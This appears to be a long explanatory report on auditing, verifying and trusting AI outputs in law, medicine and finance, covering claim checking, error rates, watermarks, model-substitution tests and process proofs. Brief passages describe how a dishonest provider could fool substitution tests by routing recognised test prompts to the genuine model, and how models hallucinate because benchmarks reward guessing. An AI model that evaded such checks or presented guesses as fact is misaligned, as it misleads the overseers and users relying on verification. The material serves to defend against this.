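# Can AI Outputs Be Verified in Practice? Auditing, Checking and Trust in Healthcare, Law and Finance

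## What it means to audit, verify or trust an AI output

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems draft clinical notes, search case law and score loan applications, and each time somebody has to decide whether to rely on the output. The output may be a text, a number, a classification, a recommendation or a decision. A person might rely on it because she has checked that it is right, because someone independent has examined the system behind it, or because she is willing to go ahead without either check. These reasons rest on different evidence, and having one does not guarantee the others, though everyday speech treats them as the same.

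Verification means establishing that a particular output is correct, using evidence independent of the model that produced it. Asking the same model whether it is sure does not count. Verification usually applies to individual claims rather than the whole output. A claim is the smallest part of an output that can be true or false by itself, and a one-page patient summary may contain dozens. The simplest check compares a claim with the ground truth, meaning the correct answer, where one exists. Checks miss some errors, and the share of outputs that are still wrong after passing is the residual error rate.

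An audit is a systematic, documented examination of a system or its records against stated criteria, by someone independent of that system. Its findings can depend heavily on which criteria are chosen. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. The newsroom ProPublica compared false positive rates and found that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants more often. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk in every group. Both sides had supporting numbers because they were using different definitions of fairness.

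According to Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) in *Can AI be Auditable?*, a system's auditability depends on whether its data, decisions and processes are available, accessible and traceable. They distinguish this from transparency (information about the system is available) and explainability (people can understand how it reaches its results). Both help an auditor, but an auditor can still examine a system that nobody can fully explain if the documents and logs exist. The EU AI Act includes requirements for technical documentation and logging.

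AI agents carry out long chains of actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says authorised parties should be able to reconstruct an agent's decisions and actions afterwards, including the tools it called and the plans it rejected. *AuditWeave* (2026), a design for recording this information, adds that a reviewer needs assurance that nobody has altered the records.

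*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) offers a rival definition, under which a research agent is auditable only if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them. A system fails if reviewers must piece its reasoning together from logs. This is a sensible requirement for a research tool, but it makes verification part of auditability, and nobody can yet verify some of the most heavily documented outputs in finance.

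Trust, finally, is willingness to act on an output without checking it further.

### Four outputs

| Output | Can someone audit it? | Can someone verify it now? |
|---|---|---|
| A credit score from a logged system | Yes | No |
| A machine-checked theorem from a closed model | No | Yes |
| A recalculated sum from a logged system | Yes | Yes |
| A prognosis from an unlogged chatbot | No | No |

Suppose a bank's system rates an applicant as low risk for a five-year loan, and the bank logs the model version, the application data and the rating. An auditor can check whether the approved model ran, whether the income figure matched the payslip and whether similar applicants got similar ratings. But she can't yet tell whether the rating is right, because the borrower could default at any time in the next five years. Vadlamani and colleagues note that ground truth for deployed systems is often delayed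 or unavailable, so they treat auditing as the statistical problem of estimating the risk that a system breaks a stated constraint.

If the score is a probability, even waiting to see whether one applicant defaults cannot show whether it was right, because a default is consistent with a 4% risk. The score can only be tested across a group, by checking its calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Of all applicants given a 4% risk, about four in a hundred should default.

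The theorem is the opposite case. Its user reaches the model through a company's interface and cannot see its training data, logs or internal workings. But the model has written its proof for Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof against fixed rules. If Lean accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, regardless of who or what wrote the proof. This is already happening in practice. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) describes OpenAI's October 2026 release of 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts, in which about 42% of the top-line results had Lean formalisations.

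They also point out that Lean checks only the formal statement it receives, and an AI system may have translated the author's theorem into a slightly different one. In one example they take from Bastounis and colleagues, a formal estimate used m+5 derivatives where the text had m+4. Bastounis and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can always detect an unfaithful translation, so someone who understands the theorem has to read the formal statement.

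A sum can be checked both by redoing it and by reviewing how it was produced. When an AI assistant adds up a quarter's invoices and the system logs the file and formula, a bookkeeper can find arithmetic errors by adding the invoices up again. She can use the log to find other errors, such as a correct total of the wrong rows.

Suppose a patient types her symptoms into a chatbot that keeps no record, and reads that she has about two years to live. No one can verify the prediction today, because there is no correct answer to compare it with, and no one can audit it later, because there is no record of which model produced it or exactly what she typed. She may still trust it enough to sell her house. Since people can trust an output that no one has audited or verified, this report treats the question of when trust is warranted separately.

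### A right answer, a fit system and a genuine run

Verifying an AI output means checking whether it is right, while validating an AI system means checking whether it is fit for a particular use. The terms have slightly different meanings in computer simulation. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) quotes the standard definitions, in which verification establishes that a program accurately represents the underlying mathematical model and its solution, and validation establishes how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended uses. Validating an AI system also depends on the intended use. A bank that validates a credit model on salaried borrowers has learned little about how well it works for farmers who are paid once a year. A validated system still produces some wrong outputs, and an unfit system produces some right ones.

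AI policy once used this vocabulary more broadly. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) defined verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely, an explicitly looser standard than mathematical proof. It focused on developers' statements about whole systems, for instance that a translation service protects the privacy of sensitive documents. Its mechanisms, including third-party audits and audit trails, remain relevant to auditing, but a developer can substantiate every such statement about a system without helping a user judge whether a particular output is correct.

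A process proof is narrower still. It is evidence that a stated model ran on stated inputs. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes one for a funding agency that scores applications with AI. The model runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can sign a record of what ran there. Anyone with that record and the reference documents can confirm the following:

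- the signature traces back to genuine hardware;
- the agency loaded the approved model, scoring rubric and prompt;
- nobody changed the output afterwards;
- the evaluated file is the one that the applicant submitted;
- the timestamp comes from a trusted authority and precedes any dispute.

An absurd score for a brilliant proposal would pass all five checks.

Process proofs also change whom users must trust without removing the need for trust. A file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, confirms that a model file is the expected one. But as *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out, it doesn't show how the developer made the model. A signed statement about the training can fill that gap, but the user then has to trust whoever signed it, and an official-looking seal can lead users to trust the statement more than they should.

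### Three meanings of origin

A process proof settles one of several questions about an output's origin, or provenance. People who ask where an output came from do not always mean the same question.

People checking an output may want to know who or what produced it, such as whether a doctor or a chatbot wrote a paragraph. They may want the model version and its inputs, which an investigator needs to reproduce a credit score or work out what went wrong with it. Or they may want the sources that support the content. A lawyer can know which research tool produced a memo and still not know whether the judgments it cites support the argument.

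*ProvenAI* (2026) distinguishes the sources an answer cites from those that shaped it, since a passage the system retrieved but never cited can still affect the wording. A citation can also point to a real paper that does not support the relationship claimed, according to *From Fluent to Verifiable*.

How much this matters depends on the case. The mathematician doesn't need to know who produced the proof, because the proof can be checked on its own. The patient has no way to judge her prognosis, because she could judge it only by its origin and it has no origin she can use.

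### When trust is warranted

The classic account of trust comes from automation research. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. It distinguishes this attitude from reliance, which is a behaviour; willingness to act would fall between the two. For example, an operator may trust a machine but not use it because engaging it takes too long.

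Lee and See want trust to be calibrated, meaning that it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capability. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it, is closely related. Distrust falls short of capability, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See also want trust to have resolution, so that it changes noticeably when capability does, and specificity, so that it attaches to a particular function.

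On this account, the loan officer should trust the credit score exactly as much as the system's capability warrants. That is the right standard, but she has no prompt way to meet it, because the evidence of capability is whether borrowers repay, which takes years to learn. She can only calibrate her trust to how the system did on old loans, perhaps under an earlier model version and in a different economy.

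For practical purposes, trust is warranted when it matches measured reliability. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) sets a stricter condition. It argues that trust always concerns a contract, meaning a specific thing the system is supposed to do, and that trust is warranted only if it is caused by the system's ability to fulfil that contract. One way to test this would be to measure people's trust, secretly make the model worse, and measure again. If trust does not fall, it was never warranted. The paper accepts two causes of warranted trust: understanding the system's reasoning and finding that it matches what good reasoning should look like (intrinsic trust), and observing the system's behaviour under a sound evaluation (extrinsic trust).

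The patient has neither basis for trust, because she cannot follow how the chatbot arrived at two years and has seen no results for patients like her. Something else is causing her trust, quite possibly the chatbot's confident, well-written prose. If a worse model that wrote equally well replaced this one, she would trust it just as much. Her trust is unwarranted in this sense even if the model happens to be good. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) allows for such a case, in which trust is appropriate without being warranted.

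Prose is a poor guide to accuracy because of how developers train language models. In pretraining, a model learns the statistical distribution of a vast body of text. This works well for spelling, which follows patterns, but badly for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which don't. The model can still produce a plausible date. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model fresh from pretraining should be expected to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to answer only if the date was known, and it gave three different wrong dates.

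Later training could teach models to abstain, but most benchmarks award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points more on average than abstaining. The results are hallucinations, content that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its sources. Errors such as wrong dates read as smoothly as correct information.

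If neither fluency nor insight is available, a track record might be enough. Durán and Formanek point out that computer simulations are opaque because they run through more steps than any human could inspect. If justified belief required inspecting every step, nobody could justifiably believe a simulation's results. Their computational reliabilism adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that yields true results most of the time, whether or not the believer can see how the process works.

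She does need grounds for calling the process reliable, and Durán and Formanek name four: verification and validation (in the simulation sense), agreement among differently built models, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge, which is rather weak by itself. These grounds must themselves be reliable, and Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of justification ends. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends their position from simulations to algorithms generally and argues against the view that justification has to come from transparency.

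The credit score fits this account well because a bank can compare past scores with repayments, build a second model of a different design, and ask its credit analysts whether the results make sense. The prognosis fits poorly, partly because nobody keeps a log of the chatbot's outputs to compare with what later happened. Auditability provides much of the evidence needed for warranted trust, although it does not make an output correct.

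A loan officer decides about one applicant at a time, and a model's average accuracy may not apply to that applicant. For example, a model could be right 98% of the time for salaried applicants, who make up nine in ten, and 68% of the time for the rest, who are self-employed. Its overall accuracy would be 95%, a correct figure that would badly mislead an officer assessing a self-employed applicant. Jacovi and colleagues argue more generally that trusting a model to be correct requires access to the patterns that separate its correct cases from its incorrect ones, which overall performance does not provide.

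Goldman's reply, which Durán and Formanek adopt, uses the example of an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good than a lucky one from an unreliable machine does. A record of reliability therefore raises the probability that a single output is correct, and reliabilists never promised certainty. This seems a sound reply to someone who thinks that averages are irrelevant to individuals, but it does not answer the self-employed applicant until the bank breaks the record down into groups that resemble him. Even then, the officer has a probability of 68%, which may be too low to act on, and has not verified the output.

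The espresso argument also assumes that the user still has the same machine. If a vendor replaces the model but keeps the product name, the old record applies to a model the bank no longer uses. The loan officer needs to know which model version scored the applicant before she can rely on the record.

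## Deciding what to check and whether checking is worth its cost

A lawyer who gets a ten-page brief from an AI research tool can't check every word equally hard before the filing deadline, so she first has to decide what to check. The same procedure works for a patient summary or a set of accounts:

1. Split the output into claims.
2. For each claim, name the cheapest check that doesn't depend on the model that wrote it.
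3. Rank the claims by how much harm an error would do.
4. Mark the claims for which no check exists.

Splitting a response into claims makes errors easier to find. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes an automatic checker based on the observation that a single hallucination is easily missed among correct text when someone judges the response as a whole. The checker copies claims word for word because a paraphrase can correct an error before anyone notices it. *CREDENCE* (2026) requires that each claim make one assertion and that the claims together cover the sentence, keep every name and not repeat each other. A claim must also make sense on its own, because nobody can check "it was later overturned" without knowing what "it" was. For sentences with nothing to check, the splitter in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim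 Verification* (2026) can return "No verifiable claim".

Suppose the tool writes: "In Hart v. Lowe (2014), the court held at page 12 that a landlord must give 30 days' notice. Later courts have followed the decision, so the tenant will probably win." (The case and the rule are invented.) Those two sentences contain five claims.

| Claim | Cheapest independent check | Harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
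| Hart v. Lowe exists | Look it up in a case database | High |
| Page 12 supports the 30-day rule | Read page 12 | High |
| Later courts have followed it | Search for later cases that cite it, and read them | High |
| The decision dates from 2014 | Same lookup as the first row | Low |
| The tenant will probably win | None before judgment | High |

The mark on the last row stops the prediction from passing as checked because everything around it was.

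Ranking matters more as documents get longer. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) simulates a reviewer who checks a fixed number of claims at random and accepts the document if all of them hold up. If one claim is false and she checks five, she has a 50% chance of finding it among ten claims and about a 6% chance among 80, so adding true claims makes the false one less likely to be caught. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 legal drafting prompts. The newer models put more citations in each document and drew on less familiar cases, which are harder to check.

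### Why some answers are cheap to check

Someone solving a Sudoku may try and abandon many combinations, but a checker only has to confirm that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes in the finished grid contains every digit once. The checker needs no evidence beyond the grid. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) contrasts such puzzles with factual recall, where confirming an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it.

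In software security, the checker has the harder job. A programmer may write a working program fairly easily, but as *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) points out, showing that it has no security holes can take a full audit. The programmer needs only one program that works, while the checker has to rule out every attack. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) makes a similar point about questions with many correct answers, where the producer needs only one of them but the checker must be able to judge any answer the producer gives.

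How long it takes to check a legal citation depends on whether the case exists. A lawyer can find a real case in a moment, but if the case doesn't exist, she has to keep searching until she is satisfied that it isn't anywhere, which Liu and colleagues note can take significant time.

The right evidence can make a hard-to-check claim easy to check. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) includes a category for tasks that are hard to answer but quick to check once the checker has the relevant context. A correct page reference provides that context for a legal claim.

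*Hard2Verify* (2025) gives some weak evidence that checking is easier than solving, even in advanced mathematics. Models judged the steps of their own solutions correctly more often than they wrote correct steps, but a model that approved every step would already judge correctly as often as it wrote correct steps.

### How many errors survive

If 10% of 1,000 claims are wrong, a check that catches 80% of errors lets 20 of the 100 wrong claims through. If it also wrongly rejects 5% of the 900 correct claims, 855 of them pass. The residual error rate is then 20 out of 875, or about 2.3%.

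In general, let *p* be the error rate before the check, *s* the share of errors caught and *f* the share of correct claims wrongly rejected. Wrong claims pass with probability *p*(1 − *s*) and correct ones with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*), so

P(wrong given passed) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

If 2.3% of passed claims are wrong and errors are independent, the chance that 40 passed claims are all correct is 0.977 to the power of 40, or about 40%. The lawyer therefore has about a 60% chance of filing at least one error.

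Errors often aren't independent. Suppose they come in groups of five, as when a model misreads one statute and bases five claims on it. A brief's forty claims then behave like eight independent ones, and the chance of at least one error falls to about 17%. The average stays at about 0.9 errors per brief because any brief with errors has at least five.

Dependence between checks is a worse problem. A second check that also catches 80% of errors, independently of the first, would cut the residual error rate from about 2.4% to about 0.5%. If it misses the same errors as the first, the rate stays at about 2.4%. A similar model may do this, which is a reason to be wary of using one as the second checker.

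The formula also treats *s* as a single number, when it depends heavily on the kind of error. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered real citations and asked 14 model configurations whether the cited text supported the claim. On court opinions, the models flagged at least 95% of citations to an unrelated case. When only the page number was wrong, they flagged between 37% and 61%. (Legal analysts agreed with 88% of the labels in a small sample, so a few of the "wrong" pages may have supported the claim after all.)

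False alarms matter too, because someone has to recheck each rejected citation, and rejecting valid ones raises the share of errors among those that pass. In Verma's results, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 60% of wrong pages and rejected 13% of valid citations. If one page reference in ten were wrong, 4.9% of those it passed would still be wrong. GPT-4o caught slightly more wrong pages, 61%, but rejected 35% of valid citations, so 6.3% of the references it passed would be wrong.

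### The verification-value paradox

A check is worthwhile when *p* × *s* × the loss from an error exceeds the time the check takes, where *p* is the chance of an error, *s* is the chance that the check catches it, and the loss is measured in equivalent working time. If a check takes four minutes, *p* is 10% and *s* is 80%, the loss only has to exceed 50 minutes. A false citation in a court filing can do far more damage than that, because courts sanction lawyers for them, so checking citations in filings is nearly always worthwhile. It is less clear that using AI is still worthwhile once the lawyer's checking time is counted.

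The legal academic Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that efficiency gains from AI bring a correspondingly greater need to verify by hand, which often leaves lawyers with negligible net value. Austin (2026), in a blog post of the same title, expresses this as an equation in which net value equals efficiency gains minus verification costs. The argument rests on lawyers' duty not to mislead the court and on two flaws in the tools: models have no built-in connection to the facts, and users can't see how they reach an answer. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, Yuvaraj calls the claim a hypothesis, which is fair. The equation is simple accounting, but whether verification costs rise with efficiency gains is an empirical question.

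*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a practitioner's reply published in November 2025 on the Canadian legal website Slaw, objects that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports, so AI moves the work around without creating a new duty. It adds that editing a mediocre draft is faster than starting from nothing, that general chatbots are the wrong tool for legal research, and that human lawyers also make mistakes. Its last objection is that Yuvaraj has no data showing that AI-found cases take longer to verify than others. A reader responded in the comments that conventional research turns up cases that exist, whereas a lawyer can spend a long time searching for an invented one.

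The time AI saves a lawyer depends heavily on how long each citation takes to check. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI drafting saves three hours on a brief with 40 citations. If each citation takes four minutes to check, checking takes 2 hours 40 minutes, so the lawyer gains 20 minutes and Yuvaraj looks right. If a tool that opens the cited passage beside the draft cuts each check to 90 seconds, checking takes an hour and she gains two hours, which seems to support the practitioner's view.

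The lawyer saves no time if checking averages four and a half minutes per citation, and invented cases can push the average past that. Liu and colleagues found that 6.6% of GPT-5.1's citations named a case that didn't exist or didn't match the reference, which would be two or three in a brief with 40 citations. If three take 15 minutes each to rule out and the other 37 take four minutes each, checking takes 3 hours 13 minutes and the lawyer loses 13 minutes overall.

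The critic's point about existing duties, however, reduces the checking time attributable to AI. If a lawyer would have spent an hour checking the citations in her own draft anyway, AI adds only the time beyond that hour. The paradox describes a lawyer with slow checks and many unreliable citations well, but it doesn't hold in general, because checks don't have to take longer when drafting gets faster.

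### What the measured times show

There are still few timings of people checking AI output, and the ones below don't cover lawyers checking citations. LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, an article sympathetic to Yuvaraj, guesses that checking 25 citations could take eight hours, or about 19 minutes each. At that pace, checking the example brief would take nearly 13 hours.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test of the passage-opening tool. In the study, 162 members of the public judged whether AI answers matched a science news article. Correct judgments took 45.8 seconds on average with the full article and 33.0 seconds with three retrieved passages, a saving of 28%. The same saving would cut the lawyer's four minutes to just under three and leave her about 65 minutes ahead, well short of the two hours in the example. A third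 group saw an AI-written explanation and needed 25.4 seconds, but accepted 86.5% of the answers when about 70% were correct. The tool should therefore show the lawyer the passage itself, even though an explanation would be quicker to read.

In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people checked claims in data-driven articles. They reached about six verdicts each in a 24-minute session, or about four minutes per verdict, including the time spent choosing claims.

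Whole documents take longer to check. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on professional tasks, experts took an average of 109 minutes to grade a piece of work that would take 404 minutes to produce. GPT-5 generated its version about 90 times faster than an expert. If the expert reviews that version and redoes the task whenever it isn't better than the human one, which was 61% of the time, the speed-up falls to 1.12 times. Redoing the task from scratch is a harsh assumption, but Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that even if repairs took no time, reviewing every output would cap the speed-up at about 3.6 times.

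The burden extends beyond law and large firms. Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026), in *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, interviewed 27 workers at small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria in 2023 and found that making a draft defensible enough to send to a client was usually harder than producing it.

### When to stop checking

People can always save time by checking less, so measuring time alone can show a gain even when they make more errors. Lijo re-analyses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants worked on a task chosen because the AI handled it badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got it right. Using AI therefore saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

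Lijo also models how long a sensible person should check. Each minute of checking is less likely to find an error than the one before, so eventually another minute is expected to save less time than it takes. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to clean up when missed, checking isn't worth the time once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that threshold, better AI lets the checker stop sooner, but she still misses errors in about 0.85% of drafts. The exact result depends on simplifying assumptions, such as at most one important error per draft. In the model, though, checking takes less time as AI improves, contrary to Yuvaraj's hypothesis.

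To decide how much to check, the checker needs to know the error rate. In Lijo's example, someone who overestimates the AI's reliability tenfold saves about 12 minutes of working time per draft but loses 33 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer, not on people. When the reviewer was told that 3% of drafts had errors, although 30% did, it checked far fewer figures than when it was told the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

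By Lijo's calculation, showing with 95% confidence that a model's error rate is below the 0.85% threshold requires checking 352 drafts of the same kind and finding no errors. The American Bar Association's Opinion 512 permits less verification when earlier testing gives a lawyer reasonable grounds to rely on a tool. But as *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out, a lawyer who can't run such tests must either verify everything or accept significant risk.

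## Establishing where an output came from

A lawyer who has tested 352 drafts from one model can apply the results to a new draft only if the same model wrote it, so she needs to know which model produced the new draft.

Establishing where an output came from involves four questions: whether an AI produced it, which model was used, whether that model ran on the stated inputs, and whether anyone can reconstruct the run later. The methods for answering them vary widely in cost, and none of them shows whether the output is correct.

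### Did an AI produce this?

A tool can attach a signed record to a file it creates. The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and works roughly as follows:

1. The camera, editor or AI tool writes a record of what it did to the file.
2. It adds a hash of the content.
3. It signs the record with a private key and attaches a certificate that names the key's owner.
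4. The recipient's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted ones.

Signing requires almost no resources, and the last step fails if anyone has altered the content since. A valid signature shows who signed the record, but the signer may have lied in it. Records are also easily lost. Screenshots don't copy them, some websites strip them out, and a doctor who pastes a chatbot's paragraph into a patient's notes doesn't carry over any record attached to the file. C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, but adoption is uneven, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*. A missing record is therefore weak evidence of anything.

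A text watermark can survive pasting because it lies in the choice of words. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the system draws one at random according to those probabilities. With SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermark, the system instead draws several candidates this way and pairs them off in a knockout tournament. In each round, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a new score of 0 or 1 for each candidate. The higher score wins each match, with ties broken at random, and the overall winner becomes the next token.

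The scores change with the preceding words, so the method doesn't favour any word overall and readers can't see a pattern. A detector with the key recomputes the scores and averages them. The average is about a half for ordinary text and higher for watermarked text.

In the simplest tournament, with one round and two different candidates, the winner scores 0 only if both candidates do. This happens a quarter of the time, so a watermarked token has a three-quarters chance of scoring 1. Over 200 tokens, ordinary text would score about 100, with a standard deviation of 7, and watermarked text would score about 150.

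The gap shrinks when the model has little choice of words. If half the tokens are practically forced, as in drug names or standard contract clauses, the expected score falls to 125. If someone instead replaces 80% of the tokens, it falls to about 110 or lower, which ordinary text often reaches by chance. Short texts are also hard to classify. A watermarked text of 20 tokens would score 15 on average, but about 2% of human texts that long would score 15 or more. The real system uses many more rounds, which strengthens the signal, but it has the same weaknesses.

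In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *How Claude's text watermark works* that future Claude models would watermark their text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges detection may miss text that is short, heavily rewritten or mixed with other writing, and may flag human text that Claude only proofread, formatted or translated. A positive result on a clinical note therefore doesn't show that Claude composed it, since the doctor may have written every sentence and asked Claude to fix the spelling.

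The watermark also can't identify the person, organisation or chat behind the text (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). As of August, Anthropic had promised to let outsiders detect the marks but hadn't yet done so, according to PPC Land's *Claude text gains invisible watermarks across 5 Anthropic products*.

AI-text detectors work without a key or the developer's help. They classify text by its style, so they can be tried on text from any model, but their errors are harder to predict. OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023. In the company's tests, it had caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. At those rates, if one document in five were AI-written, 58% of the flagged documents would be human-written.

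Those figures describe an early tool, and some later detectors have done much better in tests. But error rates go out of date as models change, and they depend on the length of the text and how much someone has edited it. Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, a court that screened 10,000 human-written filings would wrongly accuse the lawyers behind about 100 of them.

### What the EU requires providers to mark

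Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that date. The 2026 amendments give providers of older systems until 2 December 2026 to comply (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026).

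Organisations that use AI have a separate duty to label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (Hamit, 2026) reports that text is exempt if a human has substantively reviewed it, though checking the spelling isn't enough. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

By the end of July, about 190 companies and organisations had signed a voluntary code of practice that describes how to comply. Signatories can rely on the code's measures, while other companies must show that their own methods satisfy the law, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that watermarking reduces quality only in very short texts. Uuk reports that the drafters set the threshold at 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

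These rules will probably help less in hospitals, law firms and banks than on social media. Discharge letters and credit memos aren't usually published to inform the public, so the labelling duty won't normally apply to them. Many clinical notes are also shorter than 150 words. Providers don't have to mark content generated before 2 August 2026, so a missing mark doesn't show that a human wrote the text.

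### Which model answered?

A company that buys access to a model usually sees only an interface. The provider could serve a smaller model, or a compressed copy that is cheaper to run, under the same name. Asking the model what it is won't help, because a provider can instruct any model to give any name.

A statistical test can compare a service's behaviour with that of a trusted copy of the model. The tester sends the same prompts to both many times, then checks whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain. Gao, Liang and Guestrin used this approach in 2024 on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's openly available Llama models, and found that 11 gave a different distribution of answers from the models Meta had released.

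Suppose the genuine model answers "A" to a test question 70% of the time and the substitute does so 50% of the time. If the tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, about 50 queries give her a 90% chance of detecting a complete substitution. If the provider uses the substitute for only one query in ten, the service still answers "A" 68% of the time, so she would need about 4,600 queries for the same chance of detecting it.

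A dishonest provider can defeat a test of which model it is running by recognising the test prompts and sending only those to the genuine model. Closed models are harder to test because customers have no trusted copy to compare against. They can compare this month's answers with last month's, which may show that something has changed but not which model the provider now uses.

Some interfaces also reveal the probability the model gave to each token. This makes comparisons much more sensitive, although differences in hardware and software shift the numbers slightly. With or without these probabilities, the result describes the service as a whole, so a bank that finds no substitution in 5,000 test queries still doesn't know which model scored a particular applicant.

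### Did that model run on these inputs?

A process proof can answer the question for a single output. One way to produce it is with secure hardware, the kind of sealed processor area in the grant-evaluation design described earlier. The steps are roughly these:

1. The chip's manufacturer gives each processor a secret signing key and certifies it.
2. When the sealed area starts, the processor hashes the program and the model inside it.
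3. The checker sends a random number, and the processor signs it together with the hash.
4. The checker verifies the signature and compares the hash with the approved version.
5. For each run, the sealed program signs hashes of the input and the output.

The random number prevents the provider from replaying an old signature. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), which compares methods for verifying AI computation, rates secure hardware best for performance and for the range of models it supports.

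*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments on two image models in which computation on secure hardware took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as ordinary computation. Those experiments used an older Intel design whose small protected memory accounted for part of the delay, so they are a poor guide to how much current secure hardware would slow a large language model.

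Users have to trust the manufacturer and the chip's physical security. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to tap a server's memory and extract signing keys from up-to-date Intel processors. The attack requires physical access to the server, so the weakness is serious when the provider being examined owns the server.

Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust the hardware. They let one party prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret data in it, so a bank can prove that its approved model produced a credit score while keeping the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) private. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a system for this purpose. In outline, it works as follows:

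1. The bank commits to the model by giving the auditor a hash of it.
2. It rewrites the model's calculation as additions and multiplications of whole numbers, with remainders taken after division by a large prime. Lookup tables handle functions that don't fit this form.
3. It runs the calculation on the applicant's data, encodes all the intermediate values as polynomials and commits to those as well.
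4. The auditor's software checks the polynomials at a few points that the bank couldn't choose in advance.

Checking a few points is enough because two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. Suppose the calculation has a million steps, giving polynomials of about that degree, and the prime has 254 binary digits. There are then nearly 3 × 10^76 possible points, so the chance that a false calculation would pass at a random one is below one in 10^70. The rest of the cryptography is weaker than this. No known practical attack can break it, but a large quantum computer could break some of it. A hash of the bank's own commitments determines the points, so the bank doesn't have to wait for the auditor to pick them.

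Proving that a calculation was done correctly takes far longer than doing it. Scaramuzza and colleagues tested a credit model with 7,800 parameters that normally takes 6.7 microseconds to score an applicant. Producing a proof took 739 milliseconds, about 110,000 times as long, and checking it took 151 milliseconds. For the largest model they tested, an image classifier with 3.5 million parameters, each proof took 7.8 seconds. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that a full proof takes hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. They propose a check based on sampling that requires less computation.

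Even with the multiple of 110,000, a bank that has to defend one disputed credit score can easily wait a second, but a chatbot user won't wait several minutes for each reply.

A bank could also prove only a random sample of its scores. With one proof per 1,000 scores, the average proving time for the credit model falls to about 0.75 milliseconds per score. If the bank used an unapproved model for 1% of 100,000 scores, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of that model's scores. Sampling only works if the bank must commit to every score before it learns which ones the auditor has picked.

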